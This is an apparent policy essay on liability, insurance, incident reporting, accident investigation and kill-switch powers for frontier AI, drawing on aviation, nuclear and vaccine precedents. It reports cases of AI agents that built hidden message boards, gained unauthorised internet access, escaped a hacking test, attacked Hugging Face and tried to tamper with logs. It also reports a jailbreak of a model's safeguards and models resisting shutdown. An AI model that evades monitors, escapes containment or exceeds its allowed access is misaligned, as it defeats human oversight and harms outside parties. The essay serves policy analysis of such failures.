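An insurer can narrow its estimate of the risk with other evidence, such as near misses, inspections of a developer's safeguards and expert estimates. If these suggest that the yearly risk of a $100 million claim is between one in 1,000 and one in 50, claims would cost an average of $100,000 to $2 million a year. The insurer can set its premium near the top of that range and adjust it later. It can also limit its possible losses. In 1957, when hardly any commercial reactors were running, American insurers jointly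 offered nuclear operators up to $60 million of cover.

Failures that happen together are harder for insurers to handle than missing data. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million, and the chance of paying more than $20 million is only about 0.2%. If all the customers use the same model, and the 1% risk comes from a hidden flaw that would affect them all, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million, but it has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

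Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that government action could help build a strong market for AI insurance, which would speed adoption. If the gardening company's policy has such an exclusion, a strict liability rule lets the injured man collect only from the company's own assets.

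### Can insurers make AI safer?

Insurance can also make accidents more likely. A company that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can fund safety research, inspect a company, charge it more if it takes risks, make it pay part of each claim, or refuse to cover it. But some insurers have underpriced their policies to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information.

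Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that injure people other than a company's customers. These people can't punish the company for an unsafe product by leaving, as customers can. Managers' overconfidence also does the most damage when it concerns catastrophes, because managers have rarely or never experienced one.

Trout doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance without help, and would require a few large developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They would preferably do this through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would then stay within the company. Trout rejects a broad requirement to buy cover for every AI risk.

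A joint insurer would have a strong reason to investigate its members, since each member would pay for the others' accidents. But the members would also share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet, and an insurer can't price a failure that neither it nor its members have imagined. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so the recommendation calls for some caution, though the company did not fund the research.

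### Two shared funds

American nuclear operators already share the cost of major accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large power plants to buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions would provide roughly $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

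Claims under the scheme have never come close to its limit. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. The Japanese government has estimated compensation for Fukushima at more than ¥9 trillion, or roughly $60 billion. An accident that expensive in the United States would use up the fund several times over.

Congress set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine. An injured person has to apply to it before suing a manufacturer. Officials keep a table of injuries for each vaccine and presume that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it appears within a set time after vaccination. For other injuries, the applicant has to prove the cause. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the 1986 act bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design.

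| | Price-Anderson Act | Vaccine programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Reactor operators, through premiums and a charge after a large accident | Vaccine buyers, through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents |
| Limit | About $16 billion per accident | $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, with no fixed limit on medical costs |
| Effect on incentives | Operators have a reason to watch one another, but not to consider damage above the limit. | A manufacturer saves nothing by making its vaccine safer, because the tax stays the same. |

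The vaccine programme therefore depends on regulators for safety and mainly serves to compensate people and keep manufacturers in business. This arrangement is easier to defend for vaccines than for AI. Governments ask parents to vaccinate their children partly to protect others, so the public has a particular duty to those who are injured. Few uses of AI give the public the same reason to protect a developer from lawsuits.

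A version of the vaccine fund could still help when many people have small injuries that are expensive to prove in court. It would work less well after an epistemic accident, because officials can't list an injury that nobody has yet connected with the product. The first victims would have to prove the cause, just as they would in court.

Price-Anderson's shared nuclear fund is the better template for covering catastrophic harm to outsiders, since the few companies that build frontier models can afford to share large losses. But five developers would have to contribute about $3 billion each to match it. Their models might also fail at the same time if the developers had trained them in similar ways and shared the same false belief. To preserve the incentive to look for flaws, a fund could charge riskier developers more and make the developer that caused an accident pay a large first share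 of the losses.

### Proposals in the United States and Europe

The Trump administration has relied more on liability than on new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. But legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who must pay for damage by rogue agents, or how careful a developer has to be. In November, the administration's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose problems (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

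Some bills would reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would protect a frontier developer that publishes safety and transparency reports, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the protection would cover disasters such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The bill would therefore excuse ordinary negligence as well as epistemic accidents in the most damaging cases. The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, likewise offered developers protection in return for disclosing how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

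The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026), so a developer could still argue that nobody had foreseen the failure.

The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would go further. A victim who blames a careless design or a missing warning would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable. But a separate claim would make the developer strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer had taken all possible care. This claim requires that the way people used the product was foreseeable, but it does not expressly require that the danger was foreseeable. The bill doesn't define that phrase, "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", so a court might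 still ask what the developer could have known, as the New Jersey court did in *Feldman*.

The bill would also let the victim recover from the company that deployed the model if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would protect the gardener if the assistant's original developer had gone bankrupt, but it might leave the gardening company paying for a flaw it had little chance of finding. The rule would at least give that company a reason to choose a developer with good insurance.

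Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025 with Republican Josh Hawley as cosponsor. Two more senators joined in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when Durbin retires.

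The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), developers also could not use contracts to make others cover their losses. This is the clearest proposal to make developers pay for unforeseeable harm, but it applies only to catastrophes, where the developer is most likely to run out of money.

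After the hacking incidents of July 2026, lawmakers turned their attention to harm to third parties. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties called around the end of September for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In Europe, the same kind of incident has renewed calls for a law to replace the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate includes harm during testing, which the new product liability rules would mostly not cover.

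Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would suit the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim was not a customer and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anyone. Courts could also judge whether an action was unintended much more easily than whether it was unforeseeable, because they would not have to decide what experts believed beforehand. How much the law helps victims will depend on whether the final text lets developers avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care.

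The outline that the act's sponsors released in November also included civil penalties for violations, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Such penalties normally go to the government, so they could deter a developer from breaking safety rules but would not compensate a company that the developer's agents had attacked.

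## How should regulators learn from AI failures?

A developer can pay damages for an accident without anyone else finding out what caused it. Regulators therefore also need investigators with no power to punish, who look for the false belief behind a failure and warn every developer that may share it. Aviation has worked this way for decades. A few laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but no public body has the permanent job of investigating them.

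Finding the cause is urgent because every copy of a model has the same hidden flaws, so a failure will probably recur until someone corrects the flaw that caused it. The FAA estimated this kind of risk in December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash. Its analysis suggested that without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after the analysis.

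Rival developers' models may have the same flaw, since developers train them in similar ways and share many beliefs about how they work. If five developers rely on the same false assumption and each learns only from its own accidents, there will be five accidents. If the first developer explains its accident quickly, the other four may avoid theirs. OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, for example, led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins.

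### Noticing the failure

Airliner crashes are obvious, but airlines also look for smaller problems by copying data from their aircraft after ordinary flights and searching it for events such as unusually steep approaches. AI developers can search their logs in much the same way, and they often need to, because the people harmed by a failure may not notice it. But such searches find only the kinds of failure the developer thought to look for.

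Reports from outsiders can fill some of the gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines how nine American industries collect reports of accidents. Pesticides are the closest match to AI in one respect, because farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres each see a different part of the harm. All of them contribute reports on pesticides, but some AI developers give the public no way to report harm, and the forms that do exist don't always include a question about what happened.

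If the gardening company had used its form to collect the whole conversation as well as the wrong dose, its staff might have noticed that every customer who complained had mentioned a pet.

Volunteers also run public databases of AI incidents, which they compile largely from news stories and submissions. Wei and Heim think these databases are a good start but often lack the details an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the leading contributors to the best-known database come from campaign groups and other non-profits, not from the companies that hold the records.

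### Keeping the evidence

After an American air accident, the airline must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes charge of them, but evidence is sometimes lost. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the two hours of sound that investigators wanted. Congress then required recorders that keep 25 hours.

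AI developers could preserve much better evidence, since they can copy a model and its logs exactly. An investigator needs the version of the model that failed, its instructions, the full conversation or run, and a list of the tools it could use. The investigator also needs the model's settings, because a model's output is usually partly random and the same prompt may produce the failure only occasionally.

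The developer has to save the evidence before it repairs anything. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the server that agents had taken over in July, they also wiped the message board, which was the best evidence of what the agents had been doing. They had a good reason to act fast, but they could have copied the disk first.

The European Code of Practice asks developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. That helps only if the relevant logs still exist when someone recognises the incident, and keeping every conversation for years would put users' privacy at risk. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary logs after a few months but keep any connected with a complaint or an alarm.

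### What developers have to report

Airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and certain serious incidents. The rules for frontier models are newer and quite different. The Code of Practice binds only developers that have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential |
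| EU Code of Practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act | Confidential |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
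| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

Lawyers have tended to focus on the reporting deadlines. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's 72 hours a marked departure from California's 15 days. The events that trigger a report matter more, because a short deadline doesn't help if the developer never has to report.

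California requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a theft of parameters or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents did try to tamper with logs, but the law excludes deception that arises in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered a hacking test. Under the European Code, the attack was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

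None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to file a report in late May, when its staff first saw the message board and the unauthorised internet access. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted in June, probably would have. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department when a model tries to get round its safeguards or gain access it should not have. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, but the agents built their first message board during training. If the bill had been in force and the department had designated the model as covered, OpenAI would have had to report by early June, about five weeks before the attack.

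Wei and Heim warn that companies exploit vague thresholds. American rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Some carmakers denied that a problem concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the same problem. Precise wording can leave gaps too. Some states did not require companies to report a theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thief also took the key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

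But if the threshold is too low, regulators receive more reports than they can read. Wei and Heim suggest asking for a brief notice soon after a serious incident and the details later, which lets a company report before it understands what happened. The European Code does this. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

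A developer may also have to send similar reports to several places. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. New York's new office can reduce this duplication by accepting compliance with federal reporting rules in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. New York's form will also include a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance industry publisher. The answers should show how often models cause trouble before release.

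### Near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

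The FAA then invited pilots to report near misses, but they were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It soon handed the programme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names from reports before sharing them. The FAA normally doesn't penalise pilots who unintentionally break a rule if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim say the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source did.

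Near misses are useful partly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm. At that rate, a hospital that investigates every incident will usually have at least ten chances to find a problem before it seriously hurts someone. This assumes that the milder incidents have the same causes as the serious ones, which is often but not always true.

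Near misses are harder to define in AI. A popular model constantly refuses dangerous requests, and nobody could read all the reports if developers reported every refusal. Moran's bill has a better definition, which covers cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented only by luck, such as a stranger's decision, and not by the developer's own safeguards. In AISI's test, an agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. That would count as a near miss if the code would have seriously endangered the public, but not if the AI developer's own filter had blocked the code as designed.

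The bill covers only what a company officially knows. A confidential channel like NASA's would let an engineer report something odd that managers had dismissed. Such a channel does not always succeed, though. American railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did little good.

Wei and Heim suspect AI would be more like the railways than the airlines. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their employees have hardly any unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. If a regulator won the companies' trust, it might grow too close to them. These are good reasons to expect few reports from companies, but they apply less to individual employees, who may want to report a danger even when their employer does not.

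### Who should investigate?

In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Macrae (2021) argues that people already respond to AI failures too often by finding a culprit, punishing it and keeping the process secret. He likens this to blade runners, the film characters who hunt down and destroy rogue androids, and contrasts them with air accident investigators, who are nicknamed "tin kickers" because they pick their way through wreckage.

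Tin kickers look instead at the whole system, from the machine to its regulator. They don't assign blame, and they try to understand why an action that turned out badly made sense to the person who took it. They let everyone involved take part in the investigation, but they keep control of the conclusions. An investigator who followed this approach at OpenAI would spend little time on who among the on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June, and more on why those staff hadn't heard what another team had seen a month earlier.

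The NTSB largely works this way. It appoints the airline, the manufacturer and the unions as parties to an investigation because their engineers know the aircraft best, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties help establish the facts, but only the board decides the probable cause. The board has no power to regulate, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline.

This arrangement would suit AI, since most people who understand frontier models well enough to investigate them work for the developers. One weakness is that a company under investigation helps explain its own failure. The board can check that explanation against the evidence. To do the same, an AI investigator would need enough expert staff and computing power to rerun the model independently.

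Macrae notes that the NTSB has already investigated crashes involving automated cars, with mixed results. Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations the board made after a fatal crash in 2016. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company promised to build a safety management system within five years, which Macrae thought very slow. He takes this as a reason to set up proper investigations of AI soon, but it is also a reason not to rely on recommendations alone.

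For now, outsiders investigate a developer mainly when the developer asks them to. The three outside investigators corrected OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had chosen them and limited what they could examine. They could not look into how its staff had handled the earlier alarms, although other companies could probably have learned the most from that. AISI's report on its own test had a similar limitation, because a public body was investigating itself.

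A review that a company pays for can still be thorough if someone else sets its terms. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The Chemical Safety Board, an American investigator modelled on the NTSB, urged BP to commission an independent panel to examine its safety management. The panel, led by the former Secretary of State James Baker, severely criticised the company's leadership in its 2007 report. It did not look for the cause of the explosion, because the Chemical Safety Board was doing that itself. AI companies' reviews would be more convincing if a public investigator were also examining the failures.

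### Candour and blame

People who fear punishment tend to report less. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But fear of punishment can also make companies more careful. When state laws required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%, possibly because companies improved their security.

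American law deals with this conflict in aviation by keeping the investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits while allowing most of the facts in. People who sue over an accident can't use the NTSB's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence. They can usually use the investigators' separate factual reports, which contain measurements, interviews and maintenance records. A victim's family can therefore use much of what the investigators found but needs its own experts to show who was at fault.

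Legal privilege protects companies more broadly. An American company can usually keep secret its lawyers' advice and any documents it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. Some companies therefore have their lawyers commission the investigation, but courts don't always accept this. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One claimed privilege over a security firm's report. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have needed one like it even without the prospect of a lawsuit. Wei and Heim warn that companies can respond by keeping fewer records. Even their own engineers may then not learn what caused a failure.

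Moran's bill would give AI developers stronger protection than airlines have. Nobody could use a developer's report against the developer in a civil or criminal case, or obtain the report for that purpose. The same would apply to anything the developer wrote solely to prepare the report. No government could use the information in the report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to deal with a danger to the public or to enforce the reporting rules. Developers would still be liable for the incident if someone could prove the case from other evidence.

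In the gardening case, the injured man could still obtain the three complaints the company ignored, because customers wrote them before there was any report. This part of the bill is sensible. The limit on governments is more worrying, because a careless developer could put everything it knew into its report, and a state attorney general would then have to show that the evidence for any case came from somewhere else.

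The bill also protects developers that broke the rules deliberately, which the FAA's promise to pilots does not do. Congress could fix this by withdrawing the protection from developers that knowingly hid a danger or reported late. It could also protect only the developer's analysis and leave the underlying facts open to everyone. Engineers could still speculate freely about the cause, which is the candour an investigation needs most.

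### Keeping investigators apart from enforcers

The clearest way to separate investigation from regulation is to give them to different agencies, as in US aviation, where the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA regulates. An engineer can then admit a mistake to investigators without admitting it to the regulator. But two agencies cost more than one, and they would compete for the few people who understand frontier models.

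Since 2023, the law has required safety investigators in England's health service to keep what staff tell them confidential, with some exceptions. A court can order them to disclose it, but only if the interests of justice outweigh the likely effect on future investigations. This is more flexible than complete immunity, but nervous witnesses may not trust a promise that a judge can override.

California has partly separated incident reporting from enforcement, perhaps unintentionally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general seeks penalties. But the office has no experience investigating AI, and the law does not stop it from passing reports to other state agencies. In New York, one office will receive the reports, be able to make rules and handle some of the enforcement. PolicyRisk's *New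 York S 8828* says that office can also require developers to follow up after an incident, so it may learn more than California's.

CAISI is the obvious federal agency to receive confidential reports, as it does not currently regulate developers. If the draft SAFE AI Act became law, CAISI would become a regulator, like the FAA, and Congress would need to find another agency to collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation.

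Investigators also need a way to get their findings to other developers. When the FAA learns of a dangerous fault, it can order every American owner of that type of aircraft to correct it. A yearly anonymised summary of AI incidents is a poor substitute, because it may arrive many months late and leave out details engineers need. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but developers outside the group don't benefit. Some findings need careful handling. Wei and Heim point out that publishing a safety hazard mostly helps people avoid it, but that attackers can use a published security weakness.

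### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission both investigates and enforces. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the hacking incidents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) says in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

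The Commission had not opened a formal case by early December, but it could do so that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wants to know whether the agents attacked any organisations based in the EU. If it finds a breach of the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales.

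The main legal dispute is whether the Act applied to these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because they all happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

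The Commission has several possible replies. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. The exemption ends once a model is on the market, and some of the agents ran on models that the companies had released or were about to release. Article 2(8) also says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and both companies believed that their tests were contained.

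The Commission's case therefore looks reasonable for released models and weak for the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If a court agrees, the Act will barely apply to a model before release, when its developer understands it least. Legislators could close the gap by ending the exemption whenever a test affects people or computers outside the company.

Another difficulty is that the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the July incidents. It would be safer to fine a company for a failure that continued after that date, or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to the Commission's questions, which is itself a breach.

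The Commission can demand records that an invited reviewer could only request. But even a successful case may teach other developers little, because a company facing a fine has a strong incentive to let its lawyers draft the answers, and much of what the Commission learns will stay confidential.

### Who can order a model withdrawn?

Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a type until its maker corrects a fault. The European Commission has a similar power over AI. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

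The United States has no law written for withdrawing AI models from public use, but government action has already had that effect. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got the model to find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

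The episode shows that an export law is poorly suited to the task, because the danger did not depend on a user's nationality. In July, Representative Ted Lieu and his co-sponsor, Moran, introduced a bill to give the government a more suitable power. The sponsors say in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June episode and the attack on Hugging Face.

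The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to slow down, restrict or shut off their most expensive models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The government would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the incident, so it could use this power after an epistemic accident.

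The bill's wording fits its sponsors' examples poorly. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill applies only to models that a company offers to others, which leaves out the unreleased model that most of the agents used. The June episode also fits poorly, because the danger was that people would misuse the model, not that it would act against its developer's wishes.

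A sudden shutdown can also do harm, especially if a hospital or power company depends on the model. The bill requires officials to consider this when they write the rules, and it suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court.

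A company under an order would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, which would give investigators what they need. But the bill doesn't specify when the company may switch the model back on. Keeping the model offline until investigators fully understand the failure would avoid BOAC's mistake with its Comets, but understanding some failures could take years. A more practical rule would let the company restart the model once it had either found the false assumption or added a limit that prevents the same harm whatever the cause.
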